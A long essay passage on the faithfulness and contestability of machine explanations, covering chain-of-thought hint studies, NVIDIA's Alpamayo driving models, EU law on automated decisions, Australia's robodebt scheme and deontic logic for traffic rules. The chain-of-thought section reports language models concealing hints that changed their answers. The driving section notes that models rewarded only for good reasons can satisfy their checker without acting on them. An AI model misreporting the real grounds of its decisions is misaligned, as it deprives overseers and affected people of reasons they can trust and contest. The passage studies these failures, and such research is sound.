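People use reasons to predict what will happen next. If a bank says it rejected someone because of her debts, she will expect a different answer once she has paid them off. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, describes a test based on this expectation. The tester edits the input to change the factors that a model's written reasoning presented as decisive, then checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. The bank's explanation would fail this test if the bank still rejected her after she had paid off her debts.

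Fairwashing, in which a false explanation makes an unfair system look fair, complicates this objection. Such an explanation can predict most of the system's decisions correctly and fail only for the people the system treats unfairly. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, unless the tester picks cases in which the stated reason and the suspected one would lead to different decisions.

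A defender of the fourth premise can reply that reasons become predictive when an institution treats them as commitments. Once the bank has cited its debt limit, a governor can apply the limit to every applicant. The woman can then count on equal treatment in one respect, since nobody else with repayments of 46 percent will get a loan either. She still can't count on approval if she gets her repayments below the limit, unless the bank also commits to lending to people who meet certain conditions.

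The comparison with people also leaves out sanctions. A doctor who invents a reason in a patient's record can lose their licence, and a witness who lies under oath can go to prison. In ordinary life, someone who repeatedly acts against the reasons they give loses the trust of friends. These sanctions give people a motive to offer reasons they are prepared to act on, whereas a network has no career or reputation to protect.

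The obvious reply is that the operator has both. Regulators can fine a company or withdraw its permit, and engineers can retrain a network much more directly than a court can reform a person. These measures work reasonably well for bad actions, as with Waymo's recalls, but less well for bad reasons, because a company that is penalised only when its reasons fail a check benefits from any reasons that pass, whether or not they are true.

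### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Many recent language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It resembles an explanation because it comes before the answer and can influence it. To test its faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Like the woman's postcode, the hint is a known cause that the stated reasons may omit.

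Yanda Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2025. When a hint had changed its answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the design to twelve models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints included an answer suggested by the user and information about the answer in the question's metadata.

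In 10,276 of the runs, the hint changed the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was a user's suggestion, the average acknowledgement rate across models was 53.9 percent.

Using a keyword count, Young also found that about 87.5 percent of the reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. People affected by a decision are more likely to see the answer than the reasoning, so they would usually get the less faithful account.

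The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That gap is too small to explain the difference between the best and worst models, but large enough to make rankings of models with similar rates unreliable. The experiments also tested models that companies have since replaced.

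Hint experiments may also show models' reasoning at its least faithful. A model can follow a hint without doing any reasoning, so the hint's influence need not appear in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. In a long calculation, for example, the model may have to write down intermediate results in order to use them. The paper also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Decisions about people are often more like the hint experiments than long calculations, because one improper factor, such as a postcode, can change the result without the model needing to write anything down.

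### A car that writes its reasons first

NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 resembles the machines in the manifesto more closely than a multiple-choice test does. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short passage linking what it has detected to a driving decision, such as nudging right to avoid construction barriers, and then produces a path for roughly the next six seconds. The component that draws the path receives both the images and the text, so the path can depend on the text but doesn't have to.

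NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) measures whether a driving model's written reasoning agrees with the path it plans. Software converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and extracts the intended manoeuvres from the text. An example scores 1 if the two sets of manoeuvres match both along the road and across it. It scores 0 if they differ in either respect or if the software can't identify a decision in the text.

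The model first learned by imitating examples. NVIDIA then used rewards to train a small version further. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference text, and NVIDIA compared different combinations of rewards.

| Training | Grade for reasoning | Agreement between text and path | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
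| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for good reasons improved its reasons but made them agree less with its driving. Benzmüller and Lomfeld's second-network design carries a similar risk, since a network could learn to satisfy whoever checks its reasons without driving according to them. Adding a reward for agreement solved much of this problem without lowering the grade for the reasons. It also brought the model's path closer to what human drivers had done, which supports Benzmüller and Lomfeld's hope that training on reasons can make a machine's actions and justifications agree.

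A model's explanation can agree with its action without being faithful to how it chose that action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that changes lanes and produces text citing a fallen tree as the reason. If the text is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is absent. But a model could choose the path directly from the images and write a matching text alongside it, and it would still score perfectly on agreement. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

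Researchers can test for the difference by replacing the text and keeping everything else the same. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLADriveBench*, using a driving simulator with Alpamayo models and another model, ORION. ORION's text agreed better with its driving overall, but the text influenced the driving in a way that evidently didn't depend on its meaning. Inserting a text that had accompanied braking shortened the planned path by an average of 0.437 metres, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

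Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, did respond to meaning. On an empty road, a text about a car ahead made it brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled about 20 metres less than usual. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the model probably relied on the text more than it normally would, because the simulator looks unlike the real roads in its training data.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, avoided that problem by using recordings of real driving. They changed the meaning of the models' reasoning text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording. They then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning moved the path 14 to 19 percent as much as blanking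 the cameras did. For ORION and AutoVLA, the average was about 3 percent. Deleting their text or replacing it with dots had a larger effect, about 16 percent.

They also checked whether unedited texts described the paths that followed. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. The path matched the text in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, about the rate expected by chance, and in 59 of 121 for the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested. So in both studies, the model whose text best matched its driving was not the one whose driving depended most on the text's meaning.

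The coin-toss result may understate how often Alpamayo's path matches its text. Manalu and colleagues recorded which side the path ended on relative to the car's starting direction, so if the text described a nudge to the left and the car made one on a road bending right, the path could still count as contradicting the text. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people compare Alpamayo 1.5's texts and paths with the road in view. The path did what the text described in 74 of the 100 cases where the text was reliable.

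The evidence that a model's stated reasons influence its driving is also mixed. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path did not change in the one scene they tested. Across 13 models, they found almost no relationship between how well a model answered questions about causes in traffic and how accurately it predicted the car's path. Overall, the evidence suggests that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons influence its driving somewhat, but much less than its cameras do, and that nobody can tell from one of its texts which was decisive in that case.

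Training may narrow the gap. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in the later version, which had extra training to align its text and actions but also a stronger base model and more data. Foutter and colleagues trained a model with a critic that checks each step from scene to reasons to path, and the model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to artificial scenes with rare hazards. But they also found that earlier reward training had often improved Alpamayo's paths while its reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving doesn't show that the reasons have become more faithful.

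### Which uses survive low faithfulness

A justification can show that an action was permitted even if it had nothing to do with what caused the action. The governor's check of a proposed action against the traffic code is a justification of this kind. Its result depends on the code and the facts, so the facts need independent support. Yu and colleagues judged a third of Alpamayo 1.5's texts unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene, such as by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. A governor that took its facts from such a text would approve actions on false grounds.

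Stated reasons can also help warn of unsafe paths. Yu and colleagues treat the text as a specification and check whether the path carries it out. Among the 100 cases with reliable texts, 7 of the 26 paths that departed from the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it. A monitor that flagged every departure would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths, with 19 false alarms. A mismatch is informative whether or not the text caused the path. These figures rest on human judgements, which are more accurate than the automatic monitors that Yu and colleagues built.

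Institutions can use unfaithful reasons as commitments too, if they enforce them. A bank that must apply its stated debt limit to everyone treats applicants more equally than one that can choose when to cite it, even if the limit started as an excuse.

A justification is not enough for other purposes. An engineer who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know what caused the last one. An applicant deciding whether to pay off her debts or move house needs to know what the network responded to. Most importantly, a justification can't settle whether a decision rested on forbidden grounds. European law already requires more than a justification in some cases, because the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the right to information about automated decisions as covering the principles "actually applied".

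The fourth premise therefore holds for norms about conduct, as long as someone checks the facts and looks for opposing reasons, but it fails for norms about grounds. Benzmüller and Lomfeld's examples include both kinds. Much of what people demand of a driverless car concerns how it moves, whereas complaints about credit scoring and predictive policing are often about what was counted against someone.

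## Contestability and the right to challenge a decision

Suppose a woman finds out that a bank rejected her loan application because of her postcode. Knowing the reason doesn't get her the loan. She also needs someone who will hear her objection and can overturn the decision if she is right. Benzmüller and Lomfeld expect people to criticise the reasons that machines give, but criticism holds a bank to account only if it can change what the bank does.

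A decision is contestable if the people it affects can challenge the reasons for it and have a real chance of changing it. Suppose a bank's neural network rejects a woman's application because of her postcode. She could get an explanation, data correction, an appeal and recourse, and still be unable to contest the decision. An explanation would tell her that her postcode caused the rejection. Correcting her data would help only if the bank had recorded the wrong postcode, but it has the right one. In an appeal, the bank would look at the decision again, but it could do this by having a clerk run the same application through the same network. Recourse would mean changing her own circumstances to get a different result, in this case by moving house.

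According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), a person seeking recourse regards the decision as correct, while a person contesting it regards it as incorrect. They therefore need different information. For example, "Get your repayments below 40 percent of your income" is useful advice for someone who accepts the bank's limit, but not for someone who thinks the bank counted a debt she had already repaid.

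The grounds for contesting a decision are less obvious when the algorithm followed the process its programmers gave it, a problem raised in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine. One answer is to appeal to norms, as Henin and Le Métayer's 2021 framework lets people do. For example, a network can run as its engineers intended and still break a rule against using postcodes. Many people seem to want to make objections of this sort. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Of these, 28 mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weights, and 10 mentioned the use of AI at all.

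### What a successful challenge needs

A right to object is worth little unless several other things are in place:

- **Notice.** The woman has to know that the bank has made a decision about her and that a machine played a part in it.
- **Grounds.** She needs enough information to say what is wrong. She shouldn't have to prove her case at this stage. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets the standard at evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review.
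- **Standing.** The bank, regulator or court must accept her as someone entitled to object.
- **A reviewer with power to change the outcome.** The reviewer also needs information that the machine did not supply. A doctor who sees only the history that a chatbot took, as in the Utah prescription pilot, can't notice what the chatbot failed to ask.
- **An effect on later decisions.** If the network has rejected 1,000 people for their postcodes and 50 of them challenge it successfully, the other 950 still have no loan unless the bank reopens their cases and changes the network.

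The grounds are the hardest of these to supply when the system is a neural network. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI system's diagnosis, and that to do so they need four kinds of information: how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how it shares the work with health professionals. They derive thirteen specific requirements from these.

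If a doctor tells a man that a program has classed his mole as harmless, the man could ask whether the photograph was good enough, whether the program had learned from pictures of skin like his, how often it misses cancers, and whether a dermatologist had also looked at the mole. Answering him doesn't require reading the network's weights. Ploug and Holm therefore consider contestability less demanding than many versions of explainability, and they think it doesn't require hospitals to give up accurate programs. They also deny that it sets a double standard for machines and doctors.

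The answers can matter a good deal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a program correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones. If it misses 5 of the 100 cancers, then 5 of the 815 patients it clears have cancer, or 0.6 percent. If it misses 20 of every 100 cancers in patients with skin like this man's, then 20 of every 830 such patients it clears have cancer, or 2.4 percent. A fourfold difference is a good reason for a second opinion or a biopsy, though it doesn't show that the program was wrong about him.

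Figures of this kind would help the woman at the bank less. They might show that the network often rejects people from her area, which could be enough to trigger a review. But to succeed, she may have to show that her postcode counted against her in her own application, and for that she needs a faithful account of the decision. Ploug and Holm's weaker demand therefore works better for disputes about whether a machine got a fact right than for disputes about what it was allowed to consider.

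### Article 22 and the ten-euro phone contract

European law gives people more help in challenging automated decisions than most legal systems do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision.

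These rights combine what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) applies his terms to automated recruitment, where opting out of automated assessment is a form of exit and appealing the decision is a form of voice.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone. The Court thus looked at what actually determines the outcome, which is also what matters when a doctor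 signs off a machine's recommendations.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on how much such a person may find out. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit insufficient in an automated assessment. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people are entitled to under another article of the GDPR. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide it. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to do.

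In Case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company using automated credit assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. General statements about how scoring works are also insufficient. The information must concern the individual case, according to datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

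The Court tied all this to contestation, since the customer must receive enough information to exercise her rights under Article 22, including the right to challenge the decision. The word "actually" matters because a customer who hears a convenient reason instead of the real one will argue about the wrong thing.

The Court also suggested that a company might tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, but this is less useful for contesting a decision. Suppose a bank requires 50 points and an applicant has 47. She lost 5 points for her postcode and 4 for her short credit history. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with a longer credit history, since 47 + 4 = 51, or that she would have got it at a different address, since 47 + 5 = 52. She can build a longer credit history if she is willing to wait a few years, but only the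 postcode gives her something to contest. A bank that could choose which change to mention would have an obvious reason to choose the credit history. The Court's main requirement should prevent this, because a customer who learns which data the bank used, and how, will learn about the postcode.

Companies often reply that their scoring methods are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot make it a general rule that trade secrets are exempt from access. The advantage is that someone outside the company examines the method, even if the customer never does.

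### Article 86 and the postponed AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many decisions in which a person has the last word. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems, listed in Annex III, include software for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

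Article 86 provides only a right to an explanation. It doesn't require the organisation to hear an objection or appoint a reviewer who could uphold one. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that it remains overshadowed by the GDPR. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is a sensible reading of "meaningful". But if a human loan officer refuses a woman's application after taking a machine's advice, she could receive an excellent explanation and still have to look elsewhere, perhaps to discrimination law, for someone with the power to act on it.

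It is also hard to say when Article 86 applies. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment moved most duties concerning the high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU (2026) gave the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who considers the Act too demanding, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

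The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right it grants has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the provision that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk is in the first section of Chapter III, so it doesn't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no "high-risk" system to explain. A borrower could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could easily have postponed the article expressly if they had wanted to.

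An amended transitional rule may cause borrowers more trouble. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the postponed duties begin, the Act binds its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. The Council explains that this exemption extends to later copies of the same model. A private lender that never substantially changes its scoring software could therefore claim to be exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The GDPR contains no such exemption, so for now it is the safer basis for a challenge. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as well, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), those changes were still under negotiation in August.

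Driverless cars fall almost entirely outside these rules. Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure, which include those used to manage road traffic. The driving software itself falls under Section B of Annex I, which lists EU law on approving motor vehicles. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in products covered by that section, and Article 86 is not among them. Vehicle legislation will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15, on matters such as risk management and record-keeping, but these requirements don't include a right to an explanation for people the car endangers.

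### Winning a case and changing nothing in Australia

In 2019 the Australian government adopted contestability as one of its voluntary principles for AI. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses public submissions on a draft of the principles, describes contestability as broader than recourse or appeal because it also requires ways to object and a process for reviewing decisions. Australian welfare law already provided both, since people could take a disputed debt to an independent tribunal that had the power to cancel it.

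The government's "robodebt" scheme showed how little this could achieve. From 2015 a computer program compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked details, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Take a woman who earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Her annual income was 13,000 dollars, and the program would calculate

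13,000 / 26 = 500 dollars per fortnight.

It would calculate that she had earned 500 dollars in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no earnings, and the government would demand money back.

In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes until November 2019, when it gave up defending the practice in the Federal Court. For more than two years, people with the confidence to challenge a debt could win, while the program continued to produce the same kind of debt for everybody else. The people who won had notice, good grounds, standing and a reviewer with real power, but the system had no way for their success to change the next decision.

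### What experiments on fairness measure

Researchers have mostly studied contestability by asking people how fair a procedure seems. In their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues described a bank's loan process to 267 people recruited online. In every version, the bank rejected an applicant called Kim. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. They also differed in whether Kim had no right of appeal, could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could get a completely new decision from a different person. Each participant read one of the 24 possible combinations.

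Explanations made the bank's information seem fairer, and a right of appeal made its procedure seem fairer. After allowing for the other factors, the explanation accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in ratings of the information, and appeal for about 14 percent of the variation in ratings of the procedure. The employee's checks made no detectable difference to how fair the procedure seemed, and the data were about seven times more likely if the checks had no effect than if they had one. Exploratory results suggested that the checks made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

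However, the participants did not think an appeal gave Kim much say. They rated Kim's voice and influence on a scale from −3 to 3, and every average was negative.

| Kim's right of appeal | Voice in the process | Influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Objection and new information, same decision-maker | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by a different person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

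In an experiment cited by Yurrita and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues found that none of the appeal designs they tested made an algorithmic decision seem fairer. In an experiment with 223 people on the enforcement of public policy, Yurrita (2025) varied the human decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of its data. Only the profile affected how able and well-meaning participants thought the decision-maker was. People may need help to use a right of appeal. When Yurrita and other researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, the interviewees asked for help understanding decisions, support in contesting them, and clarity about who was responsible.

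People generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one, perhaps for reasons other than accuracy. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people see a human as easier to influence. In their online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. A reviewer whom applicants can influence may correct a mistake, but may also give way to a persuasive applicant whose rejection was correct.

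None of these ratings shows that appeals correct wrong decisions. In the loan experiment, Kim never appealed, and the participants judged only a description. A bank could copy that description, reject every appeal, and still get the same score. There is little direct evidence on whether explanations lead to fairer results. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl tested this in *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that explanations affected how fair an AI's recommendations seemed and how often people followed them, but did not help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

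To find out whether appeals correct mistakes, we have to count the mistakes before and after. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 wrong decisions, rejecting 600 people who would have repaid and lending to 400 who won't. Sixty of the wrongly rejected people appeal, and 40 of them win. Another 200 people, whom the lender was right to reject, also appeal, and 30 of them win. The appeals have removed 40 errors and added 30, leaving 990. These include all 400 bad loans, since nobody who received one appealed. Applicants might rate this procedure highly, and it was well worth having for the 40 people it helped, but it reduced errors by only 1%, which a survey of perceived fairness would not show.

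### Challenging a decision that took half a second

A car overtakes a cyclist at a distance of 80 centimetres when the law requires 1.5 metres. By the time the cyclist objects, the car has already passed. If contesting a decision requires a real chance of changing it, no split-second driving decision seems contestable.

The same is true of human drivers, and the law has long dealt with them. A court that finds a driver careless can't undo the overtaking, but it can impose a fine, award compensation and make the driver more careful in future. It seems best to concede that the movement itself can't be challenged, and to ask whether people can change its legal consequences and the behaviour that produced it. Driverless cars have an advantage when it comes to changing behaviour, because one software update can change how much room an entire fleet gives cyclists. But where the harm is irreversible,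 a later challenge is a poor substitute for getting the behaviour right beforehand, so it matters more who may question the settings before the cars are on the road.

The other requirements are harder to meet. The cyclist knows that a car came too close but probably doesn't know whether its software does this everywhere. The company holds the event records that could show this. Standing is also a problem, because civil courts mostly compensate people for injuries. If one in 10,000 such passes ends in a collision, for every cyclist who is hit, 9,999 others were exposed to the same risk and will usually have nothing to sue for.

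Organizations that can collect reports of many incidents are better placed than individuals to contest how autonomous cars drive. In Austin, no pupil could have known that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses across the city, but the school district had recordings and a running count. The district had no power to make Waymo stop, but NHTSA can demand a recall.

How widely contestability is defined therefore affects who can challenge a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* deliberately limits the term to individuals who have received an unfavourable decision, though they may bring in experts to help. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on public-sector AI, also includes challenges by third parties and by the people who operate a system. The narrow definition works well for a refused loan, where one person bears the loss and knows about it. In the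 school bus case, it would exclude the district, which had the evidence, and leave any challenge to children who had seen only a single car go by.

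## Obligations, exceptions and conflicts written in logic

People at the Austin school district could watch its recordings and compare them with the law on school buses. A program can make the same comparison only if somebody first writes the law in a form it can apply. Benzmüller and Lomfeld's fifth premise, that engineers can produce and check a machine's reasons in practice, depends on doing this for real norms, which have exceptions and sometimes conflict.

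The usual starting point is deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951. It adds one symbol to ordinary logic. If p stands for a statement such as "the car stops", then Op means that the car ought to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the standard definitions of the other two notions, in which ¬ means "not":

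- **Permission:** Pp = ¬O¬p. The car may stop if it has no obligation not to stop.
- **Prohibition:** Fp = O¬p. The car must not stop if it has an obligation not to stop.

Standard deontic logic, the most studied system, also includes the principle that obligations do not conflict:

¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

The car can't be obliged both to stop and not to stop. Logicians justify this by imagining every way that events could go and marking some of them as acceptable. An action is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable course of events, and the system assumes that there is at least one. If the car were obliged to do both, it would have to both stop and not stop in that course of events, which is impossible.

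Suppose no law covers whether an empty robotaxi may circle the block to avoid paying for parking. Standard deontic logic treats every act as obligatory, forbidden or optional, so a governor that finds no prohibition will report that the car may circle, even though a legislature that has never thought about empty cars hasn't permitted it. Logicians can represent such gaps by adding a symbol for what a particular body of norms states. Without one, a governor can't distinguish an act that the traffic code allows from one that no rule covers, and the lack of a rule does little to justify the act.

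### A car in the cycle lane

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a set of ordinary sentences that standard deontic logic can't handle. His example was about a man who ought to help his neighbours. A driving version goes like this:

1. The car ought to stay out of the cycle lane.
2. It ought to be that, if the car stays out, it does not signal.
3. If the car enters the lane, it ought to signal.
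4. The car enters the lane.

A sensible person could accept all four, because a signal misleads cyclists if the car doesn't move over but at least warns them if it does. The duty to signal on entering is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only because the car has broken another obligation.

Let s mean "the car stays out" and g mean "the car signals". The arrow means "if … then". The sentences become:

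1. Os
2. O(s → ¬g)
3. ¬s → Og
4. ¬s

In standard deontic logic, if A ought to be true, and it ought to be true that A implies B, then B ought to be true. The car ought to stay out, and it ought to be true that if the car stays out, it does not signal, so the car ought not to signal (O¬g). But the car has entered, and if it enters it ought to signal, so it also ought to signal (Og). These two results violate the principle that obligations do not conflict.

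This is a practical problem for a program, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A governor that reasoned this way could derive that the car ought to hit the cyclist. Dropping the principle about conflicts doesn't solve the problem, because the system's remaining rules still imply that if two obligations conflict, everything is obligatory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains.

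Rewriting the duty to signal as O(¬s → g), to match the form of the sentence about staying out, removes the contradiction, but the new formula is useless because it follows from Os alone. If the car stays out in every acceptable course of events, any statement that begins "if the car enters" is trivially true in all of them. Os therefore also implies "It ought to be that, if the car enters, it hits a cyclist."

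A better solution treats conditional obligation as a notion of its own. O(g | ¬s) means that, given that the car enters, it ought to signal. In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed a way to decide when such a statement is true. Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, ignore those in which the condition is false, and see what happens in the best of the rest. For the cycle lane, a plausible ranking is:

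| Rank | Car | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | stays out | off |
| 2 | stays out | on |
| 3 | enters | on |
| 4 (worst) | enters | off |

The car ought to stay out because it does so in the best outcome overall. The signal ought to be off if the car stays out and on if it enters, because that is the better of the two possible outcomes in each case. A single ranking of the four outcomes makes all three norms true, and the fact that the car enters contradicts none of them.

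The car's software must still determine whether to signal now. Many logicians who use conditional obligation say that the duty to signal becomes unconditional only when the car can no longer avoid entering. So a car that has planned a path through the cycle lane but can still brake ought to brake. José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a well-known system in which what counts as fixed depends partly on what people have decided to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes obligations too easy to escape, because a person could remove one by deciding to break it. Software that treated its own plan as fixed would have the same flaw, and would signal correctly while driving into a lane it could have avoided.

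Legislation contains many duties of this kind. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) points to Article 20 of the Act. Companies must make sure that their high-risk systems comply, and if a company has reason to think one does not, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Lawniczak and Benzmüller translated several such duties into Carmo and Jones's logic, and automated reasoning tools handled them successfully.

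To fit Article 20 to Chisholm's pattern, however, Lawniczak had to read it as implying that a company must not take corrective action on a system that complies. Lawniczak concedes in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading, and that reading produces no contradiction. Someone therefore has to interpret a law before translating it into logic. The same applies to the cycle lane example, where the sentence about not signalling is false if traffic law merely doesn't require a signal from a car that stays out of the lane.

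Some obligations also become impossible to meet. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) examines driving rules that include one against hitting anyone from behind. If another driver swerves in and brakes, a collision may be unavoidable, so the car can't obey. The paper revises the rule so that the car ought not to deliberately bring about such a collision, where "deliberately" implies that things could have gone otherwise. The obligation therefore lapses once the collision is unavoidable.

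However, the revision seems not to prohibit tailgating. Driving too close only risks a collision, and by the time the car ahead brakes, the collision may be unavoidable, so the tailgater never deliberately causes it. Prohibiting tailgating therefore requires a separate rule about following distance.

### Exceptions and priorities

A driver who crosses a solid line because a police officer waves her across hasn't done anything wrong. The officer's instruction overrides the rule against crossing it. A defeasible rule, like this one, holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it.

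The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe how researchers use defeasible logic for traffic rules. A program contains facts, strict rules that have no exceptions, defeasible rules that allow exceptions, and a list of which rules take priority over others. It can also have defeaters, which block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. For example, ice on a camera might block the conclusion that the road is clear without being evidence that something is in the road.

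In ordinary logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion, but in this logic it can. The logic is also sceptical, which means that if two rules conflict and neither is superior, neither conclusion follows.

In the earlier model-checking example, the order of two rules settled the conflict behind Waymo's school-bus recall. Defeasible logic lets an engineer state the priority separately from the rules. The encoding below is again an illustration, not Waymo's software.

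- **Clear the way:** if the car is impeding a priority vehicle, it ought to proceed.
- **Stop for the bus:** if a school bus shows its stop signals, the car ought to stay.

Suppose an autonomous car is waiting in front of a school bus that is showing its signals, and the software classifies the car as impeding the bus. The car must stay because of the signals and proceed because it is classified as impeding the bus, but it can't do both.

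| Superior rule | Facts about the signals | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| none | showing | neither conclusion |
| clear the way | showing | the car ought to proceed |
| stop for the bus | showing | the car ought to stay |
| stop for the bus | falsely reported as off | the car ought to proceed |

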